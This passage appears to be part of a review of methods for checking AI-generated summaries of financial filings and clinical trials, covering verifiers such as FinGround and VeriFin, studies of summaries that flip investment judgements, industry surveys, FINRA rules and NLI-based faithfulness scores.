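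Newer models still make these errors. *FinanceComplexQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with questions about long financial documents. Errors in numerical comparison often arose after the system had retrieved the relevant evidence. Systems read the wrong row of the right table, compared periods that did not match, or reported a company-wide figure as the figure for one segment. Others lost a minus sign in a cash-flow table or confused a percentage change with a change in percentage points. The best system scored 61% for accuracy on the English comparison questions, but the paper does not count the failures of each kind, so it gives no reliable rate for these errors.

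### FinGround: a different check for each type of claim

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a verifier that checks different types of claims, such as growth rates and job titles, in different ways. It first retrieves passages and tables from the filings, keeping the row and column headings attached to the numbers. It then splits the answer into claims, assigns each to one of six types, and pairs it with evidence. For a numerical claim, it extracts the value, unit, period and company, and compares them with a table cell. This should catch the false claim about Apple, because the cell for 2025 contains 62,151.

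The table shows an example of each error type, the check that FinGround uses, and its F1 (in percent) for detecting wrong claims of that type.

| Type of claim | Example of an error | Check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue of $42.3 billion instead of $38.7 billion | Exact match with a table cell | 88.1 |
| Temporal | A fall in revenue placed in the third quarter instead of the second | Extraction of the period | 92.3 |
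| Entity and attribute | The chief operating officer described as chief financial officer | Matching of names and roles | 95.6 |
| Comparative | Growth of 15% instead of 8% | Recalculation | 89.7 |
| Regulatory | An invented reference to an SEC rule | Lookup in a database of rules | 91.8 |
| Computational | A gross margin of 62.4% instead of 58.1% | Reconstruction of the formula | 90.2 |

To check a computational claim, FinGround selects one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result. It allows a difference of up to 0.5% for rounding. For Apple's total operating expenses, that would be about $311 million either way, which is narrow enough to reject the 2024 figure.

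Even a small tolerance can hide a wrong year when a figure has barely changed. Apple's iPhone sales were $200,583 million in 2023 and $201,183 million in 2024, a difference of 0.3%. FinGround avoids this error by matching reported figures exactly. The risk is greater with ratios, such as Apple's gross margin on products, which was 37.2% in 2024 and 36.8% in 2025. A tolerance of half a percentage point would accept either year's figure for the other.

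Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers to financial questions, written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its detector, a model with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 91.4, compared with 76.3 for HHEM, a general-purpose detector from Vectara, and 79.1 for the best of the other baselines. Calibrating HHEM on 500 financial examples raised its F1 to 81.7, so part of FinGround's advantage comes from its financial training data, which contained 3,200 examples. Guo and colleagues project, without having tested it, that FinGround would still lead HHEM by about 5 points if both had equal amounts of data.

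GPT-4o wrote some of the answers in this test and labelled the 3,200 examples used to train the detector. The paper is inconsistent about who labelled the test answers. It credits three financial experts, but later describes the detector's score of 91.4 as the score against GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o itself scored 95.0 on the test, which would be odd if its own labels were the answer key. Who labelled the answers makes little difference to the result, at least on a sample of 200 answers that experts labelled without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The experts agreed with 94.1% of those verdicts, and the detector's F1 against the experts' labels was 90.8.

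A bigger concern is how well the detector works on text from other models. Its F1 was 88.0 on answers from Llama-3-70B and 87.6 on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. F1 fell least for computational claims, by 1.8 points, since a formula gives the same result however the sentence is worded. It fell most for comparative claims, by 5.2 points. These claims state which company or year had the higher figure, so they are especially prone to relational errors.

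FinGround also has trouble with small errors. When Guo and colleagues tested it on 50 claims whose values were wrong by no more than 5%, recall fell to 71.4%. They give a margin of 6.3 points, which is only about one standard error for a sample of this size. The 95% interval is roughly 58% to 82%. Apple's total net sales rose only 2% from 2023 to 2024, so using the wrong year's figure can easily produce an error this small. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every numerical claim for decisions in which small errors matter.

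### The analyst pilot

For four weeks, 24 analysts at one financial firm used FinGround for 1,847 queries about 43 filings. Guo and colleagues report a false positive rate of 6.1%, based on the analysts' corrections, and a false negative rate of 3.8%, based on 27 errors that FinGround missed and the analysts noticed.

Dividing 27 by the 1,847 queries gives 1.5%, while the second rate, 3.8%, would need a denominator of about 710. That could be the number of wrong claims in the pilot, the usual denominator for a false negative rate, but the paper does not state it. The paper also gives no denominator for the 6.1%.

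The true miss rate was probably higher, because analysts could report only the errors they noticed, and an analyst who trusts the verifier has less reason to look for more. On the test set, where every claim had a label, the detector missed 9.8% of the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues describe the pilot figures as qualitative signals from an uncontrolled trial.

Of the 27 misses in the pilot, 56% were computational claims for which FinGround had not retrieved the necessary inputs. Analysts strongly preferred citations that named the table, row and column, because they could check a claim in seconds instead of minutes. FinGround cost about $0.003 per query, compared with $0.047 when GPT-4o did the checking.

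FinGround can also rewrite a wrong claim, but 4.1% of its rewrites introduced a new error. In one, it correctly found the operating income and revenue for two years but gave the rise in operating margin as 1.2 percentage points instead of 1.1. A mode that only flags or removes wrong claims avoids these new errors.

### VeriFin: a formula chosen without seeing the answer

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, published in August, rely more directly on the tags. The verifier has to establish the correct figure from filed data before it considers the model's answer:

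1. A retriever selects passages from the filing, and a language model writes an answer from them.
2. Another language model, the planner, reads the question and the passages. It proposes the line items, period, unit and formula needed to answer the question.
3. The program looks up each line item among the filing's XBRL facts. A fact qualifies only if its concept, period and unit all match. Its filed value generally replaces whatever figure the planner read from the text.
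4. The program accepts a formula only if it comes from the question itself, the filing's calculation links, a list of standard financial definitions, or a definition in the filing.
5. A solver called Z3, which determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, compares the result with the answer.

If c is the figure in the answer, the conditions are:

xᵢ = mᵢ for every line item i

v = f(x₁, …, xₙ)

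|v − c| ≤ τ

Here mᵢ is the filed value of a line item, f is the formula, and v is the expected result. The tolerance τ is half a unit in the last reported digit. For Apple's operating expenses, x₁ is 34,550, x₂ is 27,601, v is 62,151 and τ is 0.5, all in millions of dollars. If the answer is 57,467, it differs from v by 4,684 and the conditions cannot all hold, so the verdict is "violated". If the answer is 62,151, the verdict is "verified".

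The arithmetic is simple, but finding the right facts and formula is difficult. VeriFin abstains when it cannot find them, so it does not approve a claim merely because it found nothing that contradicts it.

The solver can also identify which conditions conflict, and Hall and colleagues gave models this diagnosis to help them correct their answers. On questions built from XBRL data, a general request to try again fixed 6.5% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, while a request that included the diagnosis fixed 46.3%. The two requests were tested on different sets of answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. The difference is also less impressive because the diagnosis can include the filed values that the model needs.

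### How VeriFin compared with an LLM judge

Hall and colleagues built a test set, XBRLFiling, of 600 questions about figures in the 10-Ks of 28 US companies. They removed the requested figure from the evidence so a model had to calculate it. They also used selected numerical questions from two older collections, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA. The table compares VeriFin with an LLM judge that was given the question, the evidence and the answer. The judge's counts of correct answers for GPT-5.5 follow from its published precision and accuracy, and two are approximate.

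| Writer and test set | Accepted by VeriFin | No verdict from VeriFin | Accepted by the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, XBRLFiling (600) | 304 correct, 0 wrong | 2 | 166 correct, 87 wrong |
| GPT-5.5, XBRLFiling (600) | 560 correct, 0 wrong | 0 | about 554 correct, 1 wrong |
| GPT-5.5, FinanceBench (67) | 34 correct, 0 wrong | 20 | 57 correct, 9 wrong |
| GPT-5.5, TAT-DQA (403) | 282 correct, 0 wrong | 80 | about 371 correct, 31 wrong |

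The most striking result is for Qwen3-30B, where VeriFin accepted nearly twice as many correct answers as the judge and no wrong ones. But the judge seems to have been the same model that wrote the answers, which makes it a weak baseline. VeriFin also did better, by a smaller margin, than FinDVer, an existing method that Hall and colleagues ran with Claude Haiku 4.5. FinDVer accepted about 260 correct answers and 34 wrong ones.

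With GPT-5.5 as the writer, only 3 of the 600 answers in XBRLFiling were wrong, so the results show little about false accepts. VeriFin rejected all 3, but it also rejected 37 correct answers. A company that used it with a strong model on easy questions would spend most of its review time on false alarms.

The TAT-DQA result is better evidence that the method is useful with a strong model. GPT-5.5 made more errors there, and the judge accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. VeriFin accepted no wrong answers, but it also did not approve roughly a quarter of the correct ones.

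### When the lookup itself goes wrong

XBRLFiling favours VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the calculation links in company filings, which VeriFin also uses to find its formulas. VeriFin reached a verdict on 99.7% of Qwen3-30B's answers on XBRLFiling, compared with 77.6% on FinanceBench and 79.7% on TAT-DQA. The FinanceBench and TAT-DQA figures may still be too high for ordinary use. The researchers kept only the TAT-DQA questions they could match to a filing with XBRL data, and 19 of VeriFin's 59 metric definitions were written specifically for FinanceBench.

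The verifier also makes relational errors. In one case, it checked a correct answer about fiscal 2025 against facts for fiscal 2026. In another, it confused the net value of property and equipment with the gross value and wrongly subtracted depreciation. Such errors contributed to the verifier rejecting 63 of Qwen3-30B's correct answers, about 17% of those on which it gave a verdict.

VeriFin's errors tend to be false rejections, which are usually less harmful than false accepts. If the planner picks the wrong year, its result will normally differ from the writer's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so VeriFin rejects the answer. A false accept requires the writer and the planner to make the same mistake. Both are language models reading the same passages, so an ambiguous question could lead both to choose the wrong year or the wrong version of a metric. None of the accepted answers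 with a known label was wrong in the tests, but a shared mistake remains the most plausible way for an error to get through.

VeriFin also depends on having the right filing and correct tags. If an earlier step supplies AMD's report for a question about NVIDIA, VeriFin will accept AMD's figures as correct. Tags also vary between companies. *FinVerBench* (2026), another test built on XBRL data, dropped seven of its 50 companies, some because they used non-standard tags and others because they lacked line items that the test needed. Most of those with non-standard tags were financial holding companies. A later filing may also revise a figure for the same year, and such restatements accounted for 31% of the false alarms in FinGround's tests. A verifier therefore has to identify which filing a claim refers to, as well as which year.

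### Explanations that no tag can confirm

Many sentences in a financial summary explain a figure instead of reporting one, such as "Apple's margins fell in 2025 because of tariffs." Apple's total gross margin rose from 46.2% to 46.9%, so a check against filed figures can refute the claim if it refers to the company as a whole.

A more careful version is harder to check: "Apple's gross margin on products fell from 37.2% to 36.8% because of tariffs." The percentages, years and direction are right, but the summary presents tariffs as the only cause. Apple attributes the fall to both tariff costs and a different mix of products, and adds that other costs had the opposite effect. In dollars, the gross margin on products rose despite the tariffs, from $109,633 million to $112,887 million.

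VeriFin can test the percentages by calculating them from sales and costs, but it cannot test the causal claim. Companies tag the figures in their financial statements and notes, but not management's discussion of the results, where explanations like this one appear. None of FinGround's six types covers causes either. A human reader or a verifier that interprets prose has to check the causal half of the sentence, and the small verifiers in Yin and colleagues' tests often missed errors of this kind.

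## When a summary changes the investment recommendation

Checks against filed data test one figure at a time, so they don't test whether a summary as a whole would lead an investor to a different decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether a language model reached the same investment judgement from a summary as from the full text. With plain summaries, the judgement changed for 31.5% of quarterly report sections and 24.9% of earnings calls. Part of this was random variation, because the judgement also changed for 7.0% of the sections and 5.7% of the calls when the model reread the full text.

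### How the study worked

The documents came from the S&P 100 companies and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The researchers used 300 sections of management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where a company explains its results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where executives discuss the results with analysts. The test had two steps:

1. One model compressed the document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length.
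2. A second model read either the bullet points or the full document. It then gave probabilities for three ranges of the share's total return in the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull"), or anything in between ("neutral").

*Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026), an investment newsletter article, lists the four models that wrote plain summaries as ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. The rates of 31.5% and 24.9% are for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the judgements, and the main results average the two. These three versions are small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better.

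The judging models had to ignore the share price and anything they already knew about the company. Their task, according to the prompt, was to judge how the document would change an investor's expectations, "not a full investment recommendation". "Bull" is therefore not quite the same as "buy", since a share can be too expensive to buy even when the news is good.

The researchers averaged three runs for each text and took the most likely range as the judgement. They counted a flip whenever the summary and the full text led to different judgements. Klement describes the flips as changes from buy to sell or the reverse, but a change from bull to neutral also counts.

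A flip can come from a very small shift. Suppose the full text leads to probabilities of 20% bear, 38% neutral and 42% bull, and the summary leads to 20%, 42% and 38%. The judgement changes from bull to neutral although only 4 percentage points have moved. Lee and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities:

d = ½ × Σ |p_c(v) − p_s(v)|

Here v runs over the three ranges, p_s is the probability from the source and p_c is the probability from the summary. The distance in the example is ½ × (0 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. For the plain summaries, the distance averaged 0.153 for MD&A and 0.128 for earnings calls, about three times what rereading the full text produced. Near-ties therefore probably explain only some of the flips.

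### Subtracting the random changes

Subtracting the rereading rate leaves 24.5 percentage points for MD&A and 19.2 for earnings calls. These differences probably slightly underestimate the summaries' effect, because the summaries would also have changed some of the recommendations that changed on rereading.

Klement gives higher rereading rates, about 11% for MD&A and 9% for earnings calls, but these are for Gemini alone. The study's averages hide a large difference between the two judging models. The published standard deviations imply rereading rates of about 11% and 3% for MD&A, and about 8% and 3% for earnings calls. If the higher rate in each pair belongs to Gemini, as Klement's figures suggest, the results are:

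| Judging model and document | Flips with plain summary | Flips on rereading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, MD&A | 33.0% | about 11% | about 22 points |
| Claude, MD&A | 29.9% | about 3% | about 27 points |
| Gemini, earnings calls | 23.9% | about 8% | about 16 points |
| Claude, earnings calls | 25.9% | about 3% | about 23 points |

Claude was much more consistent than Gemini when it reread the same text, but the summaries changed both models' judgements at about the same rate. So instability in the judging model can't explain most of the flips.

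Longer summaries did not solve the problem. In a test on 150 documents, the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate at every length tested, from 5 to 40 bullet points. Summaries of the same document by two different models led to the same judgement only about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries made the judgement more optimistic, while others made it more pessimistic.

### Why a flip is not necessarily an error

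A flip shows that the same model reached different judgements from the summary and the full text, but not which judgement was better. The researchers did not compare either one with the judgement of human analysts. The summary could lead to the better judgement, since a model might notice an important warning there that it overlooked in the long document.

In a commercial forecasting product, the researchers did measure the rank correlation between predicted and actual share returns in the next quarter. Their figures imply that plain summaries lowered this correlation by about an eighth compared with the full documents. Summaries from the researchers' own method, described below, raised it by 8.3%, so the full text did not always give the best forecast. But the paper reports only relative changes from three quarters of data, which makes it hard to judge how large or reliable either effect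 was.

### Relational errors, omissions and emphasis

At least three kinds of fault in a summary can change a judgement. This invented source serves as an example: "Revenue rose 8% to $54 million. A one-time order supplied half of the rise, and management expects revenue to fall next quarter."

| Fault | Summary | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relational error | Management expects revenue to rise 8% next quarter. | No |
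| Omission | Revenue rose 8% to $54 million. | Yes |
| Shift of emphasis | Growth was the main news of the quarter, although a one-time order helped. | Debatable |

All three could make an investor too optimistic, though a good verifier should reject the first summary and pass the second.

Lee and colleagues did not count how many flips came from each kind of fault, so the flip rate is not a rate of relational errors. They call the summaries "factually plausible" but did not run an NLI model, a span detector or any other standard factuality verifier on them, so the study does not show how many of the harmful summaries a verifier would have passed.

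They did examine one kind of omission, the loss of context. A language model split each source into single facts and labelled each one as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context included caveats, comparisons and anything else that affects how a reader should interpret a headline result. Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&A sections but only 9% of those in the summaries. Earnings calls are shorter, and their summaries kept most of the context.

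The researchers then took the summaries that had flipped the judgement and added back facts the summariser had left out. For MD&A, adding context restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For earnings calls, adding context restored it in 33% of cases, compared with 19% to 27% for boilerplate or random facts.

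The difference suggests that missing context caused roughly a fifth of the MD&A flips and a smaller share of the earnings-call flips. Relational errors, missing headline results, shifts of emphasis and random variation could each explain some of the others. The small verifiers tested by Yin and colleagues were worst at catching lost qualifiers.

### Better instructions and a source-checking agent

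The plain prompt asked for the 20 most material facts, one per bullet point. A second prompt told the model that another model would make an investment judgement from its summary. It asked the model to preserve the direction and confidence of the source, and to keep the comparison needed to interpret each number, such as last year's figure or the company's forecast. Klement's account implies that all the summaries were written with these instructions, but the 31.5% figure comes from summaries written without them.

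| Method | Flips, MD&A | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text read again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Prompt to preserve direction and context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Summaries from two models, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Source-checking agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| LLMLingua (deletes low-information words) | 49.8% | 59.7% |

The second prompt clearly helped with MD&A, where more context had been missing. The improvement for earnings calls was small enough to be due to chance. Even with the instruction to preserve the direction of the judgement, the MD&A flip rate was about 14 points above the rereading rate.

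The source-checking agent was the closest thing to a verifier in the study. It received two summaries written with the second prompt, one by GPT-5.4-mini and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Where they differed, the agent searched the source for the relevant terms and read short passages around them. After at least four such checks, it chose the summary that overstated less, or the more complete one if both overstated to a similar degree. It could not edit either summary because its edits in early trials tended to remove context.

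In one case, the source was a Lockheed Martin earnings call about Golden Dome, a planned US missile-defence system. Management described the opportunity as fluid and not yet quantifiable. One summary called Golden Dome and munitions "the main new upside", while the other kept the uncertainty and a warning about possible further losses on older programmes. The agent chose the second summary, which led Gemini to the same neutral judgement as the full call, whereas the first led it to "bull".

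The checking itself added little to the average result. With Gemini as the judging model, choosing between the two summaries at random gave flip rates of 22.3% for MD&A and 22.2% for earnings calls. The agent's choices reduced these to 20.3% and 18.5%, but only the reduction for earnings calls was statistically significant. Most of the improvement for MD&A therefore came from the better prompt.

The agent also focuses on differences between the summaries, so it is likely to miss a relational error that both contain. Processing the MD&A sections cost $9.07 with the agent, compared with $8.06 for the second prompt alone and $6.69 for the plain prompt.

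### Surveys of errors that reach clients

People often review AI-generated text before a client sees it. There are two 2026 surveys on whether errors still get through, both from companies that sell products meant to make AI output easier to check. Neither measured how much unchecked text reaches clients.

Macabacus, which makes software for financial models and presentations, published the more widely quoted figure in September, in *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026). This headline overstates the finding, because 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past 12 months, which would include an error seen only by a manager at the same firm. Macabacus surveyed its 75,000 users but did not state in its announcement how many replied.

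Many of the 62% were also guessing. According to the announcement, 46% thought an error had "probably" got through unnoticed. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reads this as 46% of the 62%, or about 29% of all respondents. But it could also mean 46% of everyone surveyed, which would leave only 16% with more than a suspicion. The article's title is also wrong, because it reports a share of respondents as a share of firms and presents what they believed as fact.

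Randall also reports that 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated models and content before sending them to a client. Only 23% had what Macabacus calls comprehensive guardrails, a combination of approved tools, accuracy checks, brand rules and review procedures. Respondents without this combination may still have checked the work.

The other survey, Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences or Boards* (2026), has a clearer sample: 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Of the executives, 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. This is a share of executives, not of documents, and some of the errors may have reached only board members, who are not clients. The figure also excludes errors that no audit found.

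One news article about this survey contains a relational error. In *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, Lagonsin (2026) wrote that the audits had detected the mistakes "before they reached" external audiences or board members. The percentage and the groups are correct, but the article reverses the order of events, which makes a failure of checking look like a success. There is no evidence that AI wrote the article.

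### What US rules require

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, has found that its member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise text and extract information. *GenAI: Continuing and Emerging Trends* states that FINRA's ordinary rules apply to this use as to any other technology, and firms must have a supervisory system suited to their business. FINRA says firms "may want to consider" accuracy tests, records of prompts and outputs, and human review, but it does not present these as new requirements.

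Firms are responsible for what they send to customers, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) explains how the existing rule on communications, Rule 2210, applies. All communications must be fair and balanced and must not be false or misleading. If a firm sends written material to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, a qualified supervisor must generally approve it first. Exceptions include material that neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services.

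If a firm sent an AI-generated summary with a recommendation to 30 retail customers within a month, a supervisor would normally have to approve it first. If the firm sent it to only 20, it could use its own review procedures instead, but the text would have to meet the same standards.

In July 2026, FINRA proposed letting firms decide which retail communications need approval in advance, based on risks such as the complexity of the product or the use of performance data. One reason was that the speed and volume of AI-generated communications can make advance approval difficult. FINRA's notice also allows firms to use AI tools in their supervision, provided they vet, test and monitor them. If FINRA adopts the proposal, firms could send more AI-generated text without a supervisor reading it first, and some would probably rely more on automated verifiers.

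Checking only whether the source supports a summary's claims would not be enough to meet the "fair and balanced" standard, because a summary that leaves out the one-time order and the expected fall could pass that check and still mislead a customer.

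## Clinical trial summaries and a score that does not find unsupported claims

A summary of a clinical trial can copy every number correctly and still mislead a doctor, for example by extending the result to patients the trial did not study. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested whether an NLI model could grade such summaries automatically. The model's scores had no measurable relation to the worst fault a human annotator found, which was claims that went beyond the trial record.

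### The links in a trial result

A trial result applies to a particular population, treatment, comparator and outcome, and has a direction (better, worse or no different) and a degree of certainty. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, give an example in which LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, summarised a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide and did not preserve most of these links.

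| Link | Conclusion of the abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Treatment | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Dulaglutide, at no stated dose |
| Comparator | Placebo | None |
| Outcome | Blood-sugar control over 26 weeks; no effect on body mass index | Blood-sugar control, with no time limit |
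| Direction | Better | Better |
| Certainty | The result of one trial | A general fact |

The summary has the right drug, disease and direction of effect, but a doctor could read it as covering doses and periods that the trial did not test. It also calls the drug "safe", which the abstract's conclusion does not support.

Summaries can also misstate the direction or certainty of a finding. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, had medical experts compare summaries by GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT with the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews, which combine the studies on a medical question and rate how certain the evidence is. They used the term "misinterpretation" for two kinds of error. One is a contradiction, as when a summary described atypical antipsychotics as effective against psychosis in dementia, although the review had found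 a negligible effect. The other is a "certainty illusion". One review had moderate-certainty evidence that adding a procedure inside the blood vessels to ordinary medical treatment raised the short-term risk of stroke and death. The summary presented this evidence as low quality, so a reader would take the warning less seriously than the evidence warranted.

When ChatGPT received only a review's objectives and main results, fewer than 10% of its summaries contained a factual error. It made more errors when it received the review's whole abstract except the conclusions. The experts found few invented statements and thought most of the potential harm came from misinterpreted or missing information. The automatic metrics of the time, which compare a summary's wording with that of a reference summary, gave similar scores to all the set-ups despite the differences the experts saw. Both models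 are long obsolete, but newer ones still misinterpret and leave out information.

### How often summaries broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, most of which were abstracts from leading journals. They looked for three signs of a general conclusion: a statement about a whole category of people instead of the participants, the present tense instead of the past, and a recommendation instead of a finding. The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries, with at least one of these signs.

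| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the model to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature setting from 0.7 to 0, which makes the output less random, worked better and reduced the odds of a general conclusion by 76%.

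The criteria also catch changes that would mislead few readers, so these figures are not rates of harmful errors. In one example, an abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and the summary put this in the present tense. The paper also treats odds ratios as ratios of probabilities. It describes general conclusions as 39 times more likely in LLaMA 3.3's summaries than in the abstracts, but they appeared in 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts, a ratio of about four and a half.

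The comparison with human writers is more useful because it applies the same criteria to human and AI summaries. Experts had summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors, and their summaries did not generalise significantly more or less often than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

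### A benchmark with three audiences

Williams took 200 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Of these, 146 were on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote three summaries of every trial, one for healthcare providers, one for patients, and one for the insurers and other payers who decide what to cover. This produced 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words each.

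The source for each summary was a record with seven fields: the title, a short description, the phase, the number of participants, the treatments, the primary outcomes and the results. The prompt instructed the models to use no outside information and to acknowledge missing data instead of guessing.

A small NLI model then compared each sentence of a summary with the whole record. The main score for a summary was the average entailment probability of its sentences. To test this score, one annotator graded 51 of the summaries on six dimensions, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness).

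Unsupported claims had the lowest average grade, 1.55, so at least 23 of the 51 summaries must have received the lowest grade. Factual accuracy (which covers effect sizes and other numbers) averaged 2.29, selective reporting 2.71, and the handling of statistics 2.73.

Williams then calculated rank correlations between the entailment score and the annotator's grades. A correlation of 1 means the two ranked the summaries in the same order, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.304 for overall faithfulness (95% interval 0.03 to 0.53) and −0.058 for unsupported claims (p = 0.686). The same formula gives an interval of about −0.33 to 0.22 for the second correlation, which rules out a strong relation but not a weak one.

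### Why the score misses unsupported claims

The benchmark used Sentence Transformers' *nli-deberta-v3-small*. According to the description of its larger version, *nli-deberta-v3-large*, neutral has its own score. An invented claim that the record does not mention belongs under neutral. Williams argues that a plausible invented claim can receive a high or normal entailment score because it does not contradict the record, but that explanation does not fit a model that scores neutral separately.

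Suppose a record gives the response rates for a cancer drug, and the summary adds that the drug works by blocking a certain receptor. If the record does not mention the receptor, a competent NLI model should assign most of the probability to neutral and little to entailment. The sentence would then correctly lower the summary's score.

The average scores suggest a different explanation, that the NLI model probably gave low scores to many correct paraphrases as well. That would leave little room to score the invented claims lower. The averages were 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.251 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the model had given every sentence either 0 or 1, an average of 0.16 would mean it found support for only about one sentence in six. The annotator's grades for numbers and statistics do not suggest summaries that bad.

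To illustrate the effect on the ranking, suppose the model gives 0.12 to a correct paraphrase, 0.05 to an invented claim and 0.95 to a sentence copied almost word for word.

| Summary with eight sentences | Average entailment |
|---|---|
| Eight correct paraphrases | 0.12 |
| Six correct paraphrases, two invented claims | 0.10 |
| Five correct paraphrases, two invented claims, one copied sentence | 0.21 |

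The last summary contains two invented claims and still scores higher than the one with none. This suggests that the score depends far more on how closely a summary copies its source than on whether it adds anything. That could also explain Gemini's higher average score, since the annotator gave the three models broadly similar grades.

The low scores may have several causes. The model was trained on pairs of sentences, but here it compared one sentence with a record of seven fields. Summaries for patients replace technical terms with everyday words. The prompt also required sentences such as "The record does not report side effects", which may be true even though nothing in the record states it. Entailment scores for individual sentences that people had labelled as supported or unsupported would show whether these explanations are right.

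An NLI model of the same family made the opposite mistake in the 10-K benchmark by accepting almost every answer. Its scores seem to depend heavily on how the source and claim are presented, so a cut-off that works for one kind of document may be useless for another.

Williams found a positive correlation between the contradiction score and the grade for selective reporting, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.66. Because 3 is the best grade on the annotator's scale, this means that the model found more contradiction in the more balanced summaries, unless the calculation reversed one of the scales. Williams concludes that the score is sensitive to one-sided summaries, but anyone who used it to reject them would then tend to reject the balanced ones instead.

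### What 51 grades can support

The grades are good evidence that, by one person's standard, many of the summaries went beyond their source. They don't show whether a second annotator would agree, and there are too few grades to rank the three models. Agreement matters because it is hard to distinguish explaining a source from adding to it. An annotator could fail a patient summary for explaining what a drug does, while a doctor might consider the same sentence necessary.

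"Unsupported claims" also covers errors that are not relational, such as describing a mechanism that does not appear in the record. A summary that swaps the rates for drug and placebo, which is a relational error, could lose marks for factual accuracy rather than for unsupported claims. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often relational errors occur or how well the NLI model detects them.

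Williams also tried to improve the summaries by giving the models ten published abstracts for each trial. The system chose them by embedding similarity, with a bonus for abstracts that a knowledge graph linked to the trial's drugs or diseases. Average entailment rose by 0.0125, from about 0.19 to 0.20 (p < 0.0001).

The small p-value is little evidence that the gain matters. With 1,800 pairs, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, and the test treated the pairs as independent although nine summaries came from each trial and shared the same ten abstracts. The share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points. For summaries of eight sentences, that is about one more sentence above that threshold in every ten summaries.

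It is also unclear whether the summaries became more faithful, since the score does not detect unsupported claims, their worst fault. Extra abstracts might even increase the number of such claims by supplying true facts that the trial record lacks. The prompt prohibited the use of these facts, but the original prompt had also prohibited outside information.

### Error rates in other evaluations

In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) report much lower error rates for a newsletter that summarises trials for hospital doctors. They first compared two prompts on 96 abstracts. The short prompt only asked for a summary, while the detailed one listed the items to include and told the model to leave out anything the abstract did not report. In autumn 2025 they checked another 30 summaries, by which time the newsletter used GPT-4o mini.

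| Item | Correct with short prompt | Correct with detailed prompt | Wrong in the 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 44.8% | 85.4% | 3.3% |
| Population | 91.7% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Comparator | 75.8% | 94.7% | 6.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% | 3.3% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

An omitted item counts as incorrect in the first two columns, so part of the improvement came from telling the model what to include. The 2025 check also covered the treatment and the use of a placebo and found no errors in either.

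The comparator had the highest error rate in that check, at 6.7%, but that is only two of 30 summaries. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 22%. One person made the comparisons, as in Williams's study.

A more important limit is that all seven items cover the trial's design, and none covers the direction, size or certainty of the result. A summary that reported a failed drug as a success could pass every item if it named the right patients, comparator and outcome. The newsletter also has a clinician compare every summary with its abstract before publication.

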